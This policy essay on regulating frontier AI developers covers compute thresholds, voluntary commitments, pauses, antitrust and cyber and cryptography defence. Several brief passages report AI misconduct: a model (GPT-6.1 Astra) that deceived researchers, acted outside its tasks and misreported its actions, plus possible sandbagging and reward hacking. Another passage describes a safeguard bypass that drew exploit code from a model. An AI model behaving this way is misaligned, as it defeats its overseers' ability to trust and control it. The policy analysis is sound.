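Hooker also pointed to improvements that barely change a model's training compute, such as letting it use tools or reason step by step. Scaling laws are a poor guide to when a model will acquire a particular ability, such as writing malicious software, so they don't solve this problem. Hooker preferred thresholds that change over time and combine compute with other measures of risk. The paper came out in July 2024, two months before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, and events since have mostly strengthened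 the argument.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who support thresholds, accept much of this. They argue that compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that regulators should then use tests and other evidence to decide what to do about them. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can calculate it at almost no cost before training begins, when there is no model to test. A filter also spares the makers of many thousands of small models from having to prove that their models are harmless.

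Among models of the same period, those trained with more compute still generally perform better, which is why Epoch AI could infer training compute from benchmark scores to within a factor of about two. Hooker's comparison of Falcon and Llama, like most of the striking counterexamples, involves models from different years.

Using a compute threshold as a first filter works well when it catches too many models, because regulators can exempt those that turn out to be ordinary, as the EU's procedure for exceptions allows. But it doesn't help with models the filter misses, because nobody examines them more closely. The EU can partly remedy this by designating models below the threshold. California and New York have no such remedy because they define a frontier model by compute alone.

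In September 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, partly because it concentrated on the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He then sought advice from a group of academics, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report considers compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but for most purposes it recommends combining compute with other information, such as safety test results and the number of users, rather than relying on it alone. SB 53 followed only part of this advice. It added a revenue test that limits the heaviest duties to large companies, but it doesn't cover any model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

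### Regulating developers instead of models

Another approach is to regulate selected companies and apply the rules to everything they do at the frontier. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan set out the case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and suggest that a law could apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development.

This avoids arguments about where one model ends and another begins. It would cover reinforcement learning, experiments and models the company uses only internally, whatever the size of any single run. It also suits risks that depend on how a company behaves, such as whether it protects its weights from theft. Regulators would deal with a few companies they already know, and audited accounts are better evidence than an outsider's guess about training compute.

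The California and New York laws already work partly like this, since compute determines who counts as a frontier developer and revenue determines who has the most duties. But revenue is a strange measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Under either law, a company like that could train the world's most capable model without becoming a "large" developer, though a test based on spending would cover it.

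A test based on company size will miss a small developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply. The California report raised concerns about general company-level thresholds partly for this reason. Such thresholds would also cover big firms that build nothing dangerous. Based on the budgets given earlier, a spending threshold high enough to cover only the leaders would have left out Z.ai and MiniMax. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover many companies with no interest in frontier AI, unless the law counted only spending on training general-purpose models.

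Developer-based rules therefore depend more openly on the few-firms premise than compute thresholds do. They are probably better than a fixed threshold for risks that appear first at the frontier, because they still cover the leading firms when training methods change. Legislators could also keep a compute threshold, so that a newcomer with a very large training run has to identify itself. Neither approach is much use for dangerous abilities that have become cheap to build, and regulators would have to test the models people are downloading.

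### Treaties and deterrence

Some proposals for preventing a race between countries require much more visibility than any of these laws provide. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could deter one another from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, attacks on data centres. A state can't tell how close a rival is by counting cooling fans, so it would need spies or access to the rival's computers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of 2025 would instead ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents under supervision. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data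 Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods for verifying future agreements. They could show that a country had not built another site the size of Colossus 2, which would be enough for a treaty limiting the largest sites. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would require inspectors inside ordinary data centres in both China and the United States, and neither government has agreed to let them in.

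## Rules and agreements aimed at a few companies

Companies can promise to restrain themselves without waiting for the US and Chinese governments to agree on inspectors, and this is easier when there are few companies. Four companies form six pairs of rivals that have to trust or check each other, while 200 would form 19,900.

Even four companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that they all slow down, but each earns more by carrying on, whatever the others do. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged this pressure in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's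 chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi, 2026) relays a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed, with SpaceXAI notably absent.

A few companies that watch one another can escape the prisoner's dilemma if each slows down only as long as the others do. A capable company outside the agreement is a bigger problem, because the leaders can hold back only until it catches up. After that, their restraint loses them sales without keeping the new ability out of the world. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear losing the lead to China in this way.

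### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, with no penalties for breaking them. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

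In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. But when nobody can check whether a company is keeping its promise, that promise gives rivals little reason to keep theirs.

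Sixteen companies made more demanding commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

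By March 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies, some of which had signed up after Seoul. They included all the leading American developers, though xAI had published only a draft. Zhipu was not among them. Having a published policy didn't guarantee good behaviour. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public that month, about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises.

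The promise not to release a dangerous model is harder to judge, because each company decides which risks are intolerable and can change its mind. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is a reasonable precaution for a company in a prisoner's dilemma, but if every developer reserved the same right, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

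### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could do much more than ask companies for promises. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners working on cyber defence. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

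Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. When that failed, they used export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models, wherever they lived. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Customers had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

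On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes his letter second-hand, through Reuters.

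The shutdown probably did not make anyone safer. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it shared Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. An administration official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos. That could justify caution about what a more serious bypass might expose, though Amazon had not found one.

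Anthropic responded by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more requests for harmless programming help. The company also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a bypass is, based on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. Companies can agree on such a scale more quickly when there are only a few of them.

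The reach claim held completely for a closed American model. Officials needed less than five hours and no new law. But they had no way to take Kimi K2.7 away from anyone. They made the decision in private, on evidence from a company that sells competing models, and Anthropic objected that there was no transparent legal process. One person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to secure its own AI. If more foreign customers come to agree, using this power will gradually reduce the number of people who depend on American models.

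### OpenAI slows down alone

OpenAI held back some of its work that summer without an agreement or order requiring it to. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also expanded its automatic monitoring, which required extra computing equal to roughly a fifth of the computing being monitored.

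Anthropic did not join in. Days earlier, it had argued that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two leading companies had looked at similar risks and reached different conclusions, and there was nobody to settle the disagreement. OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework while deciding whether its next model met that framework's standard.

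That model, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September, some weeks late. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and says it has stronger protections as a result. A successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI cancelled it in late September after it deceived researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks in tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorisation and one of how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

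Shelving the model seems to have done OpenAI little harm. The company was still level with Anthropic at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in late October, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Anthropic's newest model in November. Evidently, a leading company with another model on the way can skip one without losing much ground. OpenAI also had reasons for caution unrelated to its rivals. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without the August pause.

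The case is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release for safety, as the Seoul signatories promised to do. But OpenAI lost only weeks, so the case is weak evidence about whether a company would accept a longer delay.

### What a six-month pause would gain

Suppose all the leading developers stop improving their models for six months, and the best followers start three months of work behind, at the usual pace. The followers can still learn from the leaders' existing models, so they should keep up that pace and catch up after three months. Their progress after that depends on whether they can advance without anyone to copy.

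Let P be the length of the pause, L the followers' lag, and s their speed once they have drawn level, as a fraction of their usual speed. If the pause is longer than the lag, then at its end the followers are ahead by:

s × (P − L)

The pause will have delayed the world's best model by:

P − s × (P − L)

Fully independent followers continue at normal speed, so s = 1. Followers that depend entirely on distilling the leaders' models have nothing left to copy, so s = 0. For a case in between, suppose efficiency improves tenfold a year for a follower that can copy but only threefold for one that can't, and compute grows 4.5-fold a year for both. Using the earlier figures for effective compute, s = ln 13.5 / ln 45, or about two-thirds.

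| Followers | Speed after drawing level (s) | Position after six months | Delay to the world's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1 | 3 months ahead of the leaders | 3 months |
| Partly dependent | 2/3 | 2 months ahead | 4 months |
| Fully dependent on distillation | 0 | Level with the leaders | 6 months |

The middle case is probably closest to reality, because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil models but also do their own research. In that case, the leaders would give up six months of progress to delay the frontier by four, and for the last three of those months they would no longer have the best models.

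A longer lag changes the result more than anything else. If the followers are seven months behind, as some hacking tests suggest, they don't catch up during the six-month pause. The world gets the full six months, and the leaders are still a month ahead when they resume. Leaders who want to be able to pause therefore have a reason to lengthen the lag first. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic supported a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation in the summer of 2026. That should put followers further behind, but it would also make them less dependent on the leaders, so a pause that outlasted the longer lag would slow them less.

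After the pause, the leaders might retake the lead from the followers with their next model, because they have more chips, could keep buying them while training was on hold, and could read whatever the followers had published. But if the pause was meant to keep a dangerous ability out of the world until defences were ready, regaining the lead wouldn't undo the failure.

The leaders would give up less by pausing only public releases, because they could keep their private lead while followers had no new models to distil. But this would do nothing about accidents inside the companies. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, according to Fortune (2026).

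### Limits on ability instead of dates

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

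This has two advantages over a pause of fixed length. It gives a developer a reason to finish its safety work sooner, and it applies to a model however little compute went into it, so an efficient newcomer couldn't avoid it as it could a compute threshold. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner had made a similar point about OpenAI's August pause. Axios reported her view that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because companies have to.

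The companies would need a common measure of ability, and Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the N tokens that actually followed the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity usually improves smoothly as developers scale up pre-training, so it is easier to set a threshold for it than for a benchmark that a model suddenly starts to pass.

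Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer that had reached the perplexity limit could continue training this way and remain within the rules. Reinforcement learning is also the stage at which a model can learn to get high rewards without doing what its developer intended, one of the behaviours that worried OpenAI in August.

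Adding tests of programming, research and hacking would close part of this gap. However, developers might deliberately make their models score badly, or the models might do so on their own. Someone outside the companies would also have to decide which safeguards were adequate, or the agreement would have the same weakness as the Seoul frameworks.

Better measurement would not solve the problem of followers either. If the nearest follower is three months behind, a leader that stops at a limit has about three months to prove its safeguards before the follower reaches the same point. A follower that had never signed the agreement could then pass the limit without proving its own safeguards. Altman and Brockman's proposal could work for a short series of delays, but a longer series would require most of the followers to join.

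### Antitrust

Antitrust law exists to prevent agreements between a few dominant companies. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each agreed publicly the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued all four companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

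The plaintiffs argue that customers get less for their money when companies agree to progress more slowly than competition would require. They cite the July employee statement as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier. They object to rivals agreeing privately, but not to a company slowing down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes.

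The companies can reply that four executives' public support for an idea is not an agreement to restrict anything. If they did agree to restrict something, safety concerns might not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers who had banned competitive bidding argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be unreasonable, because Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the antitrust laws.

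Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Agreeing to delay a product is legally riskier when only a few companies can supply it. If four small developers made such an agreement, their customers could go elsewhere, but the same agreement among the leading developers would affect almost everyone who wants a frontier model. Sharing test methods or information about security flaws carries less legal risk than agreeing on release dates, but it also does less to slow anyone down. Companies that need binding limits would be much safer legally if Congress imposed them.

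### One project instead of several

The most ambitious strategy would merge the leading developers into a single project, which would have no domestic rivals to race against and need no agreement between companies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The commission wanted to beat China, but people who support a merger for safety reasons would use the larger lead to slow down when necessary.

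The earlier compute estimates give an idea of how much lead a merger could buy. A project with all the chips that the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025 would have had about 3.6 times as much computing as OpenAI alone. The additional lead is:

ln 3.6 / ln E

That is about four months if effective compute grows 45-fold a year, or six months if it grows 13.5-fold. With a three-month lag added, the project could pause for seven to nine months without being overtaken. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the merged project would still have to serve all five companies' customers, and merging rival organisations tends to cause delays.

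Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighed such a merger in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). It tentatively concluded that the merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing developers limit what any one of them can do, because the others have AI that is nearly as good. Whoever controlled a single project would have abilities that no company, court or legislature could match, at least for a time. If AI can do much of the work of soldiers and officials, a leader who wanted to seize power would also need less cooperation from people who might refuse.

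Forethought was also unsure about the benefits. A merger would end the race between American companies, but it might make China race harder, since Beijing would probably treat a national project as a bid for dominance. The government could protect one project better than several, but a single project would be a more valuable target for spies, and one successful theft could give away everything.

The answer depends partly on which danger seems greater. Someone who expects AI to escape human control within a few years, and thinks an extra half-year of safety work might prevent it, could reasonably accept the political risk. But the extra time helps only if the people in charge spend it on safety, and a merger gives outsiders fewer ways to make them do so. The Fable case is discouraging because officials shut down a widely used model over a bypass that, on Anthropic's evidence, exposed nothing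 special, and rival companies helped start the process. If the same officials had owned the only project, no independent developer could have tested their claim against its own models.

A merger is also hard to reverse, because a government that controls the only frontier project may not want to break it up. Competing companies can still merge later if the danger becomes clearer, so shared safety standards and some joint research seem a better first step, even though they gain less time.

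### A version with two governments

An American agreement or merger would not restrain the Chinese companies close behind, which are the most likely to catch up. But there are few of them, and the Chinese government has power over them. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for an international watchdog. OpenAI also says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. If the American and Chinese governments each restrained their own developers, the closest unrestrained competitor would be in a third country and probably much further behind. A six-month pause would then have a good chance of delaying the frontier by the full six months.

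China already regulates AI, though mostly for other purposes. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim rules on content, data and users' rights. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must register their algorithms. The rules exempt research and systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. They give Beijing regular contact with the developers but don't limit how capable a model can become during training.

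China's planned legislation could change this. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported. That includes training and internal testing, so the standards could apply to models before release. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

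These are signs that Beijing may be willing to discuss the subject, and they weaken the argument that American restraint is pointless because China would never consider restraint itself. But they are not an offer to limit Chinese models. A planning agency's announcement isn't a law, and Chinese safety standards may turn out to be mainly about content and social stability.

The two governments would also want different agreements. If both sides stopped training on the same day, America would keep its lead, which Beijing has little reason to accept. If both agreed to stop at a fixed level of ability, as in Altman and Brockman's proposal, Chinese developers could catch up while the Americans waited at the limit. Beijing should prefer that, but Washington would give up the lead it has tried to protect with four years of export controls. Washington might accept if it thought the next step was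 dangerous enough, or if China made a concession in return, such as no longer publishing the weights of its strongest models. Beijing can order its companies to keep weights closed, but so far it has let Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish theirs.

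## Using the lead of the top firms to prepare everyone else

Another strategy accepts that dangerous abilities will spread, but relies on them appearing first at a few leading companies. Everyone else then has some months to prepare before criminals can download a model with the same abilities. This strategy doesn't require Washington or Beijing to hold anyone back, and the few-firms premise only has to be true for those months.

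### Adaptation buffers and resilience

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended nonproliferation as well as deterrence. They wanted to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), agreed about the danger but thought nonproliferation would fail if it had to last more than a couple of years.

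Toner's reason is that a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to build every year, which also weakens fixed compute thresholds. A government trying to contain that ability would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

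Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between learning that an AI ability is coming and attackers getting it. Companies can lengthen the buffer by forecasting abilities earlier, for instance by testing how much their models help untrained people with biology, and by keeping model weights closed for a while to delay the spread.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what people could do with the time this lead gives them. It divides protective measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. Even if nobody controls who has the model, the company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and let fewer people open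 sensitive files (defence). It can also keep misleading documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't trust what he steals (remedy).

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that nonproliferation can make society less safe. If many products rely on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relies on containment also has few other defenses if someone steals the model's weights. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working.

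All these authors want much more spending on defence, but they disagree about delaying wider access to advanced AI. Toner values the lag before open-weight models catch up and would like it to be somewhat longer. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company gives access to a few users first and more later. Narayanan and Kapoor think most such restrictions reduce resilience in the long run, and they cautiously favour promoting open models.

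Their disagreement has since narrowed. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They add that if nonproliferation can gain only a few months, the urgent priority is to invest in resilience. Toner would be unlikely to object to that. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much freedom and competition to give up for those few months.

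They also differ on prediction. Toner's buffer begins with a forecast, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can reliably identify AI's risks before people use it, so they favour measures that help however AI develops, such as paying researchers to report software flaws. Forecasting has worked at least in hacking, where Anthropic warned in April 2026 that abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview would soon spread, and they did.

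### Four steps and a deadline

Preparing for a new ability takes four steps. Somebody has to detect it, tell the people at risk, build a defence, and get that defence into use. If each step waits for the one before, the strategy works only when:

t(detect) + t(tell) + t(build) + t(deploy) < L

L is the time from when a leading company's model first has the ability until attackers have a model that matches it. It includes any time the company keeps its model private, plus the public lag, which was two to ten months in late 2026, depending on the test.

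Suppose a company has a model for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it five months after the release, so L is seven months. If detection, warning and building the defence take a month each, users have four months to install it. That is plenty of time for a phone that updates itself overnight, but very little for a hospital that has to find the money first and test every change to its equipment.

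The leading firms' newer models will usually be better than any model attackers can download, and defenders can use them to find flaws or write fixes. Toner thinks this helps only somewhat. A better model shortens the first three steps more than the last, since it can't make a water company replace its control system.

Hacking in 2026 is an example of this sequence. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software. On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned operators of hospitals, water plants and other essential services that they had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the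 companies called this period "the defenders' window".

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 that same month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers it the open-weight model that reached Mythos's April level. Open-weight models therefore took between four and five months to match that level of hacking, and most of that time had passed when the companies issued their public warning. Software makers inside Glasswing had the full period to prepare, while a hospital administrator who first heard of the problem in August had almost none of it.

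In October, researchers disclosed so many serious flaws in widely used software that people began calling it "Black October", and emergency response teams struggled to keep up. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. Afterwards he largely stood by this, but conceded that "fine" understated the turbulence. The head start may have prevented something worse, or the original warnings may have been exaggerated. We can't tell which from the public record, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Mythos in April.

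### The weaknesses in cryptography

A more demanding test began on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

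Three days earlier, the NSA, America's code-making and code-breaking agency, and two other federal cyber offices had judged in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that use different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers. Eight large technology companies backed the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

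Detection went well because the companies found the weaknesses before releasing the models. An early sign had also come in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details without endangering anyone.

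The defence already existed too. Worry about quantum computers had led NIST, the American standards agency, to approve post-quantum methods, and many organisations had begun switching. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that AI could not have become good at breaking codes at a better time. Only deployment remained, but that is the slowest step:

| Who | What they plan or must do | Date | Months after the announcement |
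|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Buy only systems with quantum-resistant methods | From 1 January 2027 | Less than 1 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems, the critical ones first | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 |
| Google | Move its own systems | 2029 | 25 to 37 |
| US federal agencies | Change how important systems agree on secret keys | 31 December 2030 | 49 |
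| US federal agencies | Change how important systems sign data to prove where it came from | 31 December 2031 | 61 |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the dates for Google and for national security purchases, and Infosecurity Magazine gives the federal deadlines. The January date covers only new purchases, so older equipment can stay in use longer.

Anthropic and OpenAI's plan roughly fits a lag of seven months, but the federal timetable doesn't fit any lag researchers have measured. Suppose the leaders release a model with this ability after three months, and an open-weight model matches it ten months later. Federal agencies would still be three years from their deadline to finish replacing their key-agreement methods. That deadline is already earlier than the government's previous target of 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026), and NIST has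 promised a faster timetable.

This comparison may be too pessimistic. Finding a new weakness in well-studied mathematics could be much harder than the tasks in ordinary benchmarks, so followers might take longer to do it. A weakness also may not yield a practical attack, because cryptographers may call a method broken when the best attack is faster than it should be but still requires far too much computation to carry out.

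However, anyone who knows that a weakness exists has good reason to look for it. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and guessed what the companies had found. A foreign laboratory with a strong private model could do the same, and outsiders could not judge its progress from how far public open-weight models lag behind the leading ones. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

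Confidential messages need an even stricter condition. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information in order to decrypt it later. If a message must stay secret for S months after somebody sends it, the defence protects every message only if:

t(detect) + t(tell) + t(build) + t(deploy) + S < L

For medical records or the names of spies, S could be several decades, which is longer than any lag in AI will be. Upgrading protects what people send afterwards, but not the files that an adversary has already copied.

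The new methods may not last either. On 30 November Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The company found no practical way to break them, but said it was now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST remains confident in the standards, and the withheld weaknesses do not affect them. Still, organisations would be wise to build systems that let them swap one algorithm for another without replacing everything else. This costs more at first but shortens the next deployment.

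### When the fix helps the attacker

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment tests what happens after attackers have caught up. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into attacks for about $1,000 each. The model succeeded against every release they tried, all from between 17 September and 26 October. The whole project, including preparation, cost more than $100,000.

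The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12. Firefox and Chrome both release weekly updates, so a fix could be public for several days before it protects anyone. Similar attempts against Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, but Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better open-weight models.

By this stage defenders no longer have months of warning and have to beat attackers by hours. For a browser maker this is realistic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can keep a fix private until the update is ready, or send updates more often, and most users won't have to do anything. The researchers also reported a separate flaw they had found along the way, which Mozilla fixed in its 27 October release.

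However, the result complicates the use of the leaders' head start. Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, help defenders find many more flaws and so publish many more fixes. If a company finds flaws faster than it can distribute updates, its fixes may show attackers how to exploit systems that haven't been updated. Programmes that offer early access to strong models should therefore spend some of their money on getting the fixes installed.

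### Who gets the warning

Early access favours people who are already well connected. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI initially limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Soghoian understands that those who know the details of the cryptography case are sworn to secrecy. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been briefed, and advised people to assume that the problem affected the two most common families of encryption on the web. But experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. A hospital's head of computing, for example, had no way to judge which account was right.

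Confusion can cause harm. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning that preceded the year-2000 computer scare, could take important systems offline. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise recommended a measured approach for most users, but told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster.

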